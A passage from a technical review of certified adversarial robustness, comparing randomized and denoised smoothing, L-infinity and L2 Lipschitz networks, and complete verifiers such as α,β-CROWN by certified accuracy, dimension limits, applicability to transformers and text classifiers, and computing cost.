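Even the retuned figures are probably too high, because both studies tuned on the test set, as is common in the field. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images instead, every front at 2/255 and almost every front at 8/255 was worse. Having fewer images to train on could explain some of that drop.

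### Networks built for the L-infinity norm

The best deterministic results at 8/255 come from Lipschitz networks of an unusual design. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) explained in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* why the usual design fails in this norm. The usual design makes a network 1-Lipschitz in L-infinity by limiting the sum of the absolute weights entering each neuron to at most 1 and applying a 1-Lipschitz activation to each neuron separately. Such a network has difficulty representing simple logical functions.

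A network that computes the OR function of d bits must answer "off" if every bit is 0 and "on" otherwise. Any two different inputs are an L-infinity distance of 1 apart, so an ideal classifier could certify a radius of 1/2 at every input, but an ordinary Lipschitz network can't.

1. Start with all inputs at 0 and switch on one input at a time, returning it to 0 before trying the next. For each neuron, add up the sizes of the d resulting changes.
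2. For an input, this total is 1, because only its own switch affects it. A weighted sum whose absolute weights total at most 1 can't raise the total, and neither can the activation. The total is therefore at most 1 for every neuron, however wide or deep the network.
3. The gap between the two class scores has a total of at most 2, so at least one switch moves it by no more than 2/d.
4. That switch must change the answer, so the margin before or after it is at most 1/d. The certified radius is half the margin, or at most 1/(2d).

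For MNIST, which has 784 inputs, the limit is about 0.0006. Zhang and colleagues proved the same bound for every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on how many inputs are 1. They also proved that these networks can't approximate the maximum of two or more inputs, whatever their size or activation.

A neuron that computes a maximum avoids the problem, because each switch can then move its output by a full 1. L-infinity distance networks use neurons of the form

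$$y = \max_i |x_i - w_i| + b,$$

which measure the L-infinity distance from the input to a learned point w. Each is automatically 1-Lipschitz in this norm. If every $w_i$ is −c and b is −c, for a large enough c, the output is exactly the largest input, which is OR for inputs of 0 and 1. Two layers can represent any Boolean function.

MaxMin, the pairwise sorting activation described earlier, also computes maxima, but only of two values at a time. A MaxMin network would need at least 11 layers to approximate the maximum of 784 inputs, while earlier experiments used no more than four. On MNIST at radius 0.3, a MaxMin network certified 2.0% of images, compared with 92.6% for a distance network.

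SortNet, also from Zhang and colleagues, uses all the sorted values instead of only the largest. Each neuron shifts its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and adds them with weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. Setting ρ to 0 gives a distance network. Sorting is slow, so training keeps each value with probability 1 − ρ and takes the largest one kept. The i-th largest value is taken only if it is kept and all larger ones are dropped, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), so the average result equals the weighted sum.

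The table compares these networks with MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10. Figures are certified accuracy in percent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Network | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance network, original training | 50.9 (60.3) | 33.3 (56.8) |
| Distance network, improved training | 54.1 (60.6) | 40.1 (54.3) |
| SortNet | 56.7 (66.0) | 40.4 (54.8) |
| SortNet with generated images | – | 41.8 (54.8) |
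| MTL-IBP, as retuned by CTBench | 64.4 (78.8) | 35.4 (54.3) |

At 8/255, SortNet and MTL-IBP have almost the same clean accuracy, but SortNet certifies 74% of the images it classifies correctly, while MTL-IBP certifies 65%. At 2/255, low clean accuracy limits SortNet's certified accuracy, which would be less than 2 points above MTL-IBP's even if SortNet certified every correct prediction.

The 41.8% comes from *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, which added ten million generated images. Without them, its own runs of SortNet reached 39.7%, below the published 40.4%. The extra images helped far more on CIFAR-100, raising SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

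*CTBench* covers only interval-based training, on the grounds that it has a universal advantage over other methods. SortNet's 2022 result contradicts this at a perturbation radius of 8/255. The 2026 study by Kaulen and colleagues also covers only interval-based training, so the plateau near 35% is specific to that family. Deterministic certification has exceeded it with other methods.

### Which method leads where

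The table gives the highest certified accuracies, in percent, from the studies discussed here. A dash means that they contain no smoothing result.

| Dataset | L-infinity radius | L2 radius needed | Smoothing | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.80 | – | 98.5 (TAPS) |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.40 | – | 94.0 (IBP) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.43 | at least 70.7 | 64.5 (MTL-IBP) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 25 | 41.8 (SortNet) |
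| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 0.43 | – | 30.7 (MTL-IBP) |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 1/255 | 0.43 | – | 9.5 (SortNet) |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 1/255 | 1.52 | about 38 | at most 22.4 (LipNeXt) |

TAPS trains a network by bounding its first part with intervals and running an adversarial attack on the rest. Smoothing is barely competitive on MNIST. Even if the network predicted the same class for all 100,000 noisy copies of an image, certifying an L-infinity radius of 0.3 would require noise with a standard deviation of 2.2, more than twice the difference between a black pixel and a white one.

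Carlini and colleagues' test on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images supports the lead that smoothing showed at 2/255 in Chen and colleagues' small test. Their lower bound on certified accuracy is 65.5%, a point above MTL-IBP's best figure, and their clean accuracy is 91.2%, compared with 79.9%. However, they used a classifier pretrained on extra data. Without that data, their lower bound is 63.8%, which is too low to show whether smoothing or MTL-IBP is ahead. L2 Lipschitz networks do worse when their guarantees are converted to L-infinity. *LipNeXt* reports 55.8% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 108/255, just short of the 0.43 needed to cover an L-infinity radius of 2/255, so its network certifies at most 55.8% there after conversion.

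Deterministic methods are almost certainly ahead at 8/255. Of the recent smoothing systems with results at an L2 radius of 1.0, only Hedayatnia and colleagues' system, at 46.6%, exceeds SortNet's 41.8%. It would have to lose less than 5 points between radii 1.0 and 1.74 to stay ahead, but Salman and colleagues' best results fell from 40% to 25% over almost the same range.

On full-size ImageNet, smoothing leads at 1/255, which requires an L2 radius between 1.0 and 2.0. Lei and colleagues certify 32.6% at an L2 radius of 2.0, so they certify at least that share at 1/255. LipNeXt certifies 22.4% at an L2 radius of 1.0, so it can certify no more than that at 1/255. It is unclear whether smoothing also leads on the two smaller versions of ImageNet, because 1/255 requires the same L2 radius there as 2/255 does on CIFAR-10, where smoothing does well.

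### The dimension barrier

Changing the noise distribution can't remove most of the √d penalty. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proved that no smoothing method that uses only the top class's probability can certify useful accuracy at L-infinity radii much above the order of 1/√d. That scale is 4.6/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.66/255 for ImageNet, though the theorem does not specify the constant. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) found the same rate for a broad class of noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each pixel. In both analyses, Gaussian noise is about as good as possible. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) showed that for a fixed L-infinity radius, the noise variance in almost every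 pixel must grow in proportion to d, until the noise overwhelms the image.

Real photographs may be less affected than the theorems suggest. The first result assumes that the noise must not blur together any two inputs at an L-infinity distance of 1 or more, including two images that differ in a single pixel. A photograph classifier rarely needs to distinguish such images. Cohen and colleagues observed that doubling an image's resolution allows about twice the L2 radius. Since √d also doubles, the L-infinity radius stays about the same.

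A certifier can get past the barrier by measuring more about the base classifier than one probability. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* cites an algorithm that does this but is 100 times slower. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes another, which samples from two noise distributions and also adds computation. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) splits each image into two smaller ones and smooths them separately. With equal halves, the limit on the L2 radius given by its formula is about 2.8 times as high but scales with dimension in the same way.

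## What can be certified on large modern architectures

Smoothing is usually the only way to certify a large network that someone else designed and trained. Carlini and colleagues used it to certify predictions from a transformer with 305 million parameters. The transformer image classifiers in the annual competition for neural network verifiers have at most 76,000 parameters. Lipschitz networks can have billions, but their designers must build in the Lipschitz constraint from the start.

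### Denoised smoothing step by step

Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of a pretrained network that performs poorly on very noisy inputs. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, as the denoiser.

The two methods add noise in slightly different ways. Smoothing adds it to the full-strength image, giving $x + \sigma z$, where z is standard normal noise. A diffusion model learns from images that fade as the noise grows. At timestep t, it receives

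$$\sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\,z,$$

where $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. Dividing this by $\sqrt{a_t}$ restores the image to full strength and leaves noise with a variance of $(1 - a_t)/a_t$. The two kinds of noise therefore match when

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1 - a_t}{a_t}.$$

The whole procedure is short:

1. Choose σ and find the timestep that satisfies the equation. For σ = 1, $a_t$ must be 0.5, which the ImageNet denoiser reaches at about step 258 of 1,000.
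2. Add Gaussian noise of strength σ to the image and multiply the result by $\sqrt{a_t}$, which is 0.71 in this example.
3. Run the denoiser once, set to timestep t, to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate and count the answer as one vote.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh noise, and calculate the radius from the votes as in ordinary smoothing.

This σ applies to pixel values from −1 to 1, so σ = 1 here is the same as 0.5 on the usual scale.

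Generating a picture from pure noise normally takes hundreds of denoising passes, each of which removes some noise and then adds back a little less. Carlini and colleagues used a single pass, which is much faster and gave better results. They argue that the input to the first pass already contains all the available information about the original image, and that the fresh noise added in later passes can only destroy some of it.

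The ImageNet experiments combined a 552-million-parameter denoiser with BEiT, the transformer mentioned above. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a 50-million-parameter denoiser and an 87-million-parameter vision transformer. The basic method used all of these networks without retraining them.

### Certifying a model behind an interface

The procedure needs only a class label from the classifier, not its weights. A user could add the noise and run the denoiser locally, then send the denoised images to a commercial model. Carlini and colleagues note that denoised smoothing works with black-box classifiers, though they ran both networks on their own hardware.

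Certifying a remote model adds some practical conditions. If the model replies in free text, a fixed rule has to turn each reply into one of the classes. The replies may be random, since the theorem covers random classifiers, but each must be an independent draw, and a service that returns stored answers to repeated queries could violate this. The provider also must not change the model, because a certificate for one version does not apply to the next. Certification also takes many queries, one per vote. Certifying a single image took 10,000 votes in the ImageNet experiments and 100,000 in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

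The denoiser must also produce images similar to the classifier's training images, and one trained on everyday photographs may not do this for X-rays. The certificate would still be valid, but the votes would be split among more classes, so the certified radii would be small.

### A different and weaker classifier

As with any smoothed classifier, the certificate covers the whole pipeline, not the original model, so users who query that model directly aren't protected. The pipeline is also slower than the original model. Each prediction needs many passes through the denoiser and classifier, and one pass took 1.5 seconds per ImageNet image on an A100 GPU.

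Clean accuracy falls as well. BEiT's accuracy on ImageNet drops from 88.6% to 82.8% at σ = 0.25 and to 60.0% at σ = 1.0. The CIFAR-10 transformer's accuracy drops from 97.9% to 88.1% at the lowest noise level unless it is fine-tuned on denoised images.

Many large vision models do more than classify. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, measured what denoising does to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, on four tasks. These are the results for the largest version they tested:

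| Task | Measure | Original images | Low-noise denoising | High-noise denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Accuracy, % | 97.5 | 98.0 | 83.5 |
| Segmentation | Overlap with true regions, % | 76.9 | 77.0 | 63.2 |
| Image retrieval | Average precision, % | 88.9 | 88.6 | 66.5 |
| Depth estimation | Error (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

High-noise denoising raised the depth error by 57%. In one example, it removed a boat from the picture, and the segmentation map was empty.

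The two noise levels are far apart. On the denoiser's standard schedule, the high setting (timestep 396) corresponds to σ = 1.0, the strongest noise that Carlini and colleagues used. The low setting (timestep 10) corresponds to about 0.02, at which even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of only 0.09. The experiment leaves out σ = 0.25 and 0.5, where the trade-off is likely to be most useful. Belousov and colleagues describe using one noisy copy per image, and a vote over many copies would probably recover some of the lost accuracy.

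They also attacked the model with changes of up to 3/255 per colour value. With low-noise denoising, the most effective attack reduced classification accuracy to 2.2%. High-noise denoising made every attack ineffective, but smoothing can't certify this result because changes of this size can reach an L2 distance of 4.6, and 100,000 votes at σ = 1 can certify a distance of at most 3.81.

### What verifiers can handle

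Verifiers certify the original network, but they need its weights and must support every operation it uses. The VNN-COMP competition is the best regular measure of their progress. Eight teams entered in 2025 and seven finished. The organizers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and four teams chose a machine that had a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

An instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which may total at most six hours. Scoring for each instance works as in 2026, with a heavy penalty for wrong answers. The organizers then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which stops benchmarks with many instances from dominating the total.

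α,β-CROWN won by solving 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the regular track, or 95%. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437. Its developers say that it needs no tuning, which matters to someone who isn't an expert in verification.

The 95% figure makes large networks look easier to verify than they are. In Kaulen and colleagues' per-benchmark tables, 1,080 of the instances involve two text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these. All 124 of its failures were on image classifiers. The next table includes the largest networks and the hardest image benchmarks, some from a separate track for benchmarks that fewer teams voted to include.

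| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators, some with transformers | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 1 pixel to 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
| Residual network on Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
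| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

The vision transformers have the lowest success rate, although every other benchmark in the table includes much larger networks. The large lattice networks and generators have only a few inputs, so a verifier can split the input region into small boxes.

VGG-16 is the most impressive entry because it is a full-size ImageNet classifier, though its design dates from 2014. α,β-CROWN proved 17 of the 18 properties and found a counterexample to the other. The time limits averaged no more than 20 minutes. However, in some properties the attacker can change only one pixel, and 18 instances are far too few to estimate certified accuracy on ImageNet.

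The vision transformers are tiny by current standards. BEiT has about 4,000 times as many parameters. The benchmark's networks have only two or three layers with three attention heads each, use batch normalization instead of layer normalization, and were trained adversarially. Their clean accuracy was only about 60%. The tools had 100 seconds to prove robustness within an L-infinity radius of 1/255. The benchmark excludes images that an attack could break and those that simple linear bounds could already certify, so the 62.5% success rate isn't a certified accuracy. Only three of the seven tools solved any of these instances.

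Transformers are hard for bound propagation partly because attention multiplies variables together. In an ordinary layer, each input is multiplied by a fixed weight. In attention, both factors depend on the image. If p is at least $l_p$ and q is at least $l_q$, a standard linear lower bound on their product is

$$pq \ge l_q\,p + l_p\,q - l_p l_q.$$

The error in this bound is $(p - l_p)(q - l_q)$, which can be as large as the product of the two ranges' widths. Wide ranges in one layer therefore cause even larger errors in the next.

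Several benchmarks use networks that their creators simplified for verification. The object-detection benchmark, for example, replaces most of the YOLOv2 network with a much smaller one. Someone who has to certify an existing network can't make such changes, so the competition results may overstate what verifiers can do for them.

The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 ranked tools and 3,618 instances, but still included VGG-16 and the same two small vision transformers. α,β-CROWN won again. *Clip-and-Verify*, a paper by its developers Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, lists victories in every year from 2021 to 2025. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Building a competitive verifier evidently no longer takes years. Ladner and colleagues also ranked a deliberately simple baseline that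 runs only an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN. It came ninth, ahead of four other tools, so quick bounds are reasonable to try first.

### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz certificate requires a limit on how much the network can magnify any change to its input. Dot-product attention, the kind in standard transformers, has no such limit. It replaces each token, a vector representing an image patch or a piece of text, with a weighted average of all the tokens. Without the learned matrices, the weight of token $x_j$ in the new value of token $x_i$ is proportional to $e^{x_i \cdot x_j}$.

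Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number: 0, s and −s. The first token has a dot product of 0 with all three, so the weights are equal and its new value is 0. Now change the first token from 0 to 1/s. Its dot products with the other two become 1 and −1, and for large s its new value is about

$$s \cdot \frac{e - e^{-1}}{1 + e + e^{-1}} \approx 0.575\,s.$$

A change of 1/s in the input moves the output by 0.575s, so attention magnifies the change by a factor of about 0.575s². This factor is about 58 when s is 10 and 5,750 when s is 100, and it exceeds any fixed constant when s is large enough.

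Real images have bounded pixel values, so a transformer can still have a finite Lipschitz constant on valid images. But the bound for each attention layer grows with the square of the token size, and multiplying these bounds over many layers gives certified radii close to zero. Layer normalization, which divides each token by the spread of its values, limits token size, but it also turns tiny differences into large ones when a token's values are almost identical. Brau and colleagues note that this magnification grows without limit as the spread approaches zero.

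They describe several replacements:

- **Squared distance.** The weights depend on $-\|x_i - x_j\|^2$ (with learned matrices applied to the tokens) instead of the dot product. In the example, the tokens at s and −s would then have almost no influence on the first token when s is large. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows.
- **Rescaled scores.** Training limits the size of the dot products.
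- **LipsFormer.** This design replaces every part of the transformer that lacks a finite constant. It uses a scaled cosine similarity for the dot product, subtracts the mean without dividing by the spread, and puts weights on the residual connections.

All of these designs require training a new network, so they don't help certify an existing one. They also haven't yet produced strong certificates. In their October 2026 survey, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider these designs better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.

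### Language models

Even defining the threat model is difficult for text. A picture looks the same after a small change to every pixel, but words are discrete, and replacing one can reverse a sentence's meaning.

The text benchmark in VNN-COMP, safeNLP, handles this by working with embeddings, the vectors that a language model (here Sentence-BERT) uses to represent sentences. The benchmark represents each vector with 30 numbers, and a small network with one hidden layer assigns it to one of two classes. One of the benchmark's two classifiers detects users asking whether they're talking to a robot, since the law may require a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other concerns medical questions to which a chatbot might give harmful advice.

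The permitted changes to each sentence are represented by a box, the smallest one containing the embeddings of all the sentence's variants. These variants were generated by altering characters and words and by having another language model, Vicuna, rephrase the sentence. A verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the right class. α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647.

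These proofs cover only the small classifier and treat Sentence-BERT's output as given. A rephrasing that the researchers didn't generate may lie outside the box, and a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence. The researchers suggest using such verified classifiers to filter the inputs to larger systems, but a proof about the filter gives no guarantee about the language model behind it.

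Other studies cited by Kaulen and colleagues use threat models closer to the text, including word substitutions, symbol substitutions and deletions. The field has no standard benchmark for these, which makes results hard to compare. Film reviews have been the most common test data, and a wrong answer about them does little harm.

Gaussian smoothing doesn't apply directly to text because there is no way to add a small amount of noise to a word. Noise can be added to the embeddings, but only with access to the model's internals, and an L2 radius in embedding space doesn't show which sentences it covers. Without that access, the noise has to be applied to the text itself, for example by randomly deleting or replacing words. This requires a different theorem, and the certificate would hold only if the attacker changes no more than a set number of words. That assumption fits attacks on chatbots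 poorly, because the attacker can usually write the whole prompt.

The attention problem also affects Lipschitz bounds in language models. Even if the Lipschitz constant is finite, replacing one word with another moves the embedding by a fixed distance, which may be large. The certified radius must exceed that distance to cover even one substitution.

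## What training, prediction and certification cost

With randomized smoothing, most of the computing time goes to certifying individual inputs. With Lipschitz networks it goes to training, and with complete verifiers it goes to a minority of difficult inputs. A user trains the network once and computes a prediction for every query, but certifies only the inputs that need a proof.

### Smoothing

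Lei and colleagues measured the time taken to certify one ImageNet image on a single A800, a data-centre GPU. "Classical" smoothing here means a network trained on noisy images, without a denoiser. The last column is the total time divided by the number of votes.

| System | Votes | Time per image | Time per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical smoothing | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s | 0.8 ms |
| Denoised smoothing | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 23 ms |
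| DensePure, one run per noisy copy | 10,000 | 17 min 8 s | 103 ms |
| DensePure, five runs per noisy copy | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 314 ms |
| rRCM-B | 10,000 | 6 s | 0.6 ms |
| rRCM-B | 100,000 | 53 s | 0.5 ms |
| rRCM-B-Deep | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 1.0 ms |

The times per image understate how long denoising takes, because the denoised systems used a tenth of the votes. At 100,000 votes, denoised smoothing would take almost 39 minutes per image. rRCM-B avoids this extra time because it has no separate denoiser. Lei and colleagues report an average 85-fold saving over denoised smoothing in their introduction, but the ImageNet timings show a 39-fold saving at equal votes.

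Batch size and software also affect these figures. The classical network processed 4,000 noisy copies at a time while the others processed 100, and rRCM-B used a faster code library. Other measurements of classical smoothing are somewhat higher. Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image on an A100, and *RRISE* gives an estimate for the full validation set that is equal to about 108 seconds per image.

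On CIFAR-10, classical smoothing took 4 seconds per image, rRCM-B took 16 and denoised smoothing took 52. rRCM-B is no longer faster than classical smoothing here, probably because classical smoothing uses a much smaller network for these small images.

Predicting a class without certifying it takes far less time. At the rates in the table, 1,000 votes take 0.8 seconds with classical smoothing, 0.6 seconds with rRCM-B and 23 seconds with denoised smoothing. Using fewer votes doesn't always reduce the time in proportion. A batch of 100 denoised copies took about 2.3 seconds, while Carlini and colleagues reported 1.5 seconds for a single pass, so a nearly empty batch may take almost as long as a full one.

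The methods differ just as much in how much training they need. Denoised smoothing can reuse existing networks, while classical smoothing needs a training run for each noise level. rRCM-B's fast certification depends on a training run of 600,000 steps with 4,096 images each, or about 1,900 passes through ImageNet. Lei and colleagues then fine-tuned the network for another 150 passes at each of three noise levels.

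### Lipschitz networks

A Lipschitz network's prediction and certificate come from the same run, so certification adds almost nothing to the cost of a query. *LipNeXt* reports how long one epoch of ImageNet training takes on a machine with eight H100 GPUs:

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | GPU-hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 1.4 |
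| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 1.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 2.4 |

The smaller LipNeXt has about 12 times as many parameters as BRONet but trains slightly faster. Much of its speed advantage comes from training with 16-bit numbers, which modern GPUs process very quickly. LiResNet was trained with 32-bit numbers because its calculations sometimes overflowed in the 16-bit format. BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers, which take roughly as much memory and computation as 64-bit numbers in the available software. In LipNeXt, keeping a weight matrix orthogonal adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

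*LipNeXt* doesn't give the total number of training epochs. If it was 100, training the two-billion-parameter network would have taken about 237 GPU-hours. Getting the best results at both ImageNet radii requires training a separate network for each.

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, measured how much the Lipschitz constraint slows training by training the same architecture with and without it. With the constraint, each step took 2.36 times as long for batches of 30 images, but only 1.09 times as long for batches of 100. They explain that the network recomputes its constrained weights once per step, regardless of batch size. This can't be the whole explanation, because the constraint added 108 milliseconds per step at the smaller batch size and only 22 at the larger. A fixed overhead of 108 milliseconds would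 have made each step take 1.43 times as long with 100 images. They used batches of eight for their larger images, where the overhead may be higher still.

### Complete verifiers

A complete verifier can finish in a fraction of a second if an attack or the first bounds settle the question (CROWN's bounds took 0.03 seconds per image on one small MNIST network). Otherwise, branch and bound may run until the time limit.

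Even a few timeouts can take up most of the total running time. On one of the networks that Wang and colleagues tested with a one-hour limit, β-CROWN timed out on 3% of properties, which added 108 seconds to the average time per property, and the older method timed out on 36%, which added almost 22 minutes.

Competition scores are a poor guide to speed. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the 2025 competition dropped its bonus for fast answers, so a proof that takes a tenth of a second earns the same score as one that finishes just before the time limit. A user who needs quick answers has to look at the running times.

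Networks that verifiers can handle also take more computation to train, because certified training computes bounds at every step. Tuning multiplies that computation. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, for example, tried 300 configurations for each method and benchmark.

### Smoothing and Lipschitz bounds on the same network

Massena and colleagues also compared the speed of the two certificates on one segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. They measured the share of pixels certified to stay correct under any change with an L2 norm of up to 0.1. On 128-by-128 photographs of pets, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to certify a larger share than the Lipschitz bound did from one run. At that point, smoothing was about 2,000 times slower.

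The Lipschitz calculation is fast because it needs only a sort. Each pixel has its own certified radius, and the squared radii of the pixels an attacker changes can't add up to more than the square of the attacker's limit. The program therefore counts how many pixels the attacker could change within that limit, starting with the least robust.

In a second experiment, Massena and colleagues used a separate network for each method on 1,024-by-1,024-pixel street scenes. They ran smoothing on 100 images with an A100 GPU and chose the best noise level for each row.

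| L2 radius | Method | Runs of the network | Pixels certified correct | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | Smoothing | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 |
| 0.1 | Smoothing | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 |

With enough runs, smoothing certified 1.3 percentage points more of the pixels than the Lipschitz network at the smaller radius and 7.5 points more at the larger, but it took about 600 times as long.

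Running the network seems to take only a small part of that time. At radius 0.17, doubling the number of runs from 60 to 120 added only 3 seconds, or 0.05 seconds per run. The other 57 seconds probably went mainly on statistical tests for about a million pixels. A pixel that receives 120 votes has only 121 possible counts, so a program could calculate the test result for each count once and then look it up. If that eliminated the 57 seconds, smoothing would take about 6 seconds and be 60 times slower than the Lipschitz network instead of 600. It would still be too slow for live video, one of the uses Massena and colleagues had in mind.

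### Cutting the number of votes

The simplest way to speed up smoothing is to use fewer noise samples. Reducing rRCM-B's sample from 100,000 to 10,000 made certification nine times faster on ImageNet and lowered certified accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.0 points at radii up to 2.5. The certificates remain valid, but using fewer samples lowers the maximum radius that can be certified.

Lin and colleagues compared standard smoothing with several faster methods on an A100:

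| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | What it assumes about the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 9.8 s | 123.5 s | Nothing |
| Early stopping | 1.2 s | 24.9 s | Nothing |
| Accelerated Smoothing | 0.4 s | 6.2 s | A second network can predict its vote counts |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 0.7 s | 10.8 s | It is nearly linear across the range of the noise |

Early stopping uses Voráček's confidence sequences and keeps the guarantee. On networks trained with noise, its certified accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of standard smoothing's at every radius tested, and it was five to eight times faster.

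Accelerated Smoothing requires a lot of computation before the first query. Generating training data for the second network took 180 to 190 hours, about as long as standard smoothing takes to certify 5,400 ImageNet images. Lin and colleagues note that the method has no formal guarantee. *RRISE* also moves computation offline, by training an estimator to predict the certified radius in one pass.

Laplace-bridged smoothing is Lin and colleagues' own method. It works as follows:

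1. Run the network once on the clean image, and compute how its internal features respond to small changes in each input value.
2. Treat that response as linear, and calculate how the noise would spread out the class scores. The method models the scores as Gaussian.
3. Replace the Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. The formula for this step is the Laplace bridge.
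4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the top class has the highest probability, and compute the radius as in ordinary smoothing.

The linear approximation in step 2 is reliable only for small changes, but smoothing uses much larger noise. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the Gaussian when the scores vary little. Their theorem doesn't cover the error from treating the network as linear, which is one reason the method's radii aren't certificates.

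The speed advantage is also smaller than it looks. In the 10.8 seconds the method takes on an ImageNet image, standard smoothing could draw about 8,700 real votes, enough to certify radii up to about 3.16σ with a valid guarantee. The saving is much larger on weak hardware. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, the method cut the time for one CIFAR-10 network from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds. Standard smoothing could draw only about 200 votes in that time, which would limit the radius to 1.83σ.

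### A budget for one million inputs

The table applies these timings to one million inputs. The audit certifies each input once, with no deadline. The live service receives one million queries spread evenly over one day, and its GPUs are never idle. The last column covers a service that only predicts. It uses 1,000 votes per query for smoothing and one run of the network for the other methods.

| Method | Average time per certificate | Audit, GPU-hours | GPUs to certify live | GPUs to predict live |
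|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical smoothing, 100,000 votes | 80 s | 22,200 | 926 | 10 |
| Early stopping | 24.9 s | 6,900 | 289 | 10 |
| Denoised smoothing, 10,000 votes | 232 s | 64,400 | 2,686 | 269 |
| DensePure, 10,000 votes | 3,140 s | 872,000 | 36,343 | 3,635 |
| rRCM-B, 10,000 votes | 6 s | 1,700 | 70 | 7 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | under 0.007 s | under 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete verifier, CIFAR-10 | at least 6 s | at least 1,700 | at least 70 | 1 |

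All rows except the last are for ImageNet, and the GPUs differ between sources, so only large differences matter. The LipNeXt figure comes from its training speed. A training epoch includes a forward pass on each of about 1.28 million images, so a forward pass alone must take less time per image than training does.

The verifier row assumes a network like *CTBench*'s MTL-IBP network for radius 8/255. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, the 0.6% of images left unresolved for that network alone add 6 seconds to the average time per image. If 3% of inputs reached a one-hour limit instead, the audit would take at least 30,000 GPU-hours.

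An audit rarely needs to certify all million inputs. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate certified accuracy to within about one percentage point, which reduces the computation to about 220 GPU-hours for classical smoothing and 640 for denoised smoothing. Certifying the full million is necessary only if every input needs its own certificate.

A live service can't rely on an earlier audit in that way, because a certificate for one image doesn't cover the next. It also has to respond in time, and with classical smoothing on one GPU, a user would wait 80 seconds for a certificate. Splitting the votes among 80 GPUs would cut the wait to about a second, but the total computation would stay the same. The service could reduce computation by answering every query with 1,000 votes and certifying only the ones where a mistake would be serious. Certifying 1% of a million daily queries with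 classical smoothing takes about 10 GPUs, in addition to the 10 for predictions.

A service that uses a verifier must handle searches that run out of time. A one-second limit would keep the delay short, but every input that needs a longer search would get no certificate.

Adding the assumed 237 GPU-hours for training LipNeXt hardly changes the comparison. Classical smoothing takes that long to certify about 10,700 images, so LipNeXt uses less computation for larger sets, even if training the smoothed network took no computation. However, LipNeXt's certified accuracy on ImageNet is much lower, and more computation at query time cannot raise it.

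## How a certificate of either kind can be false

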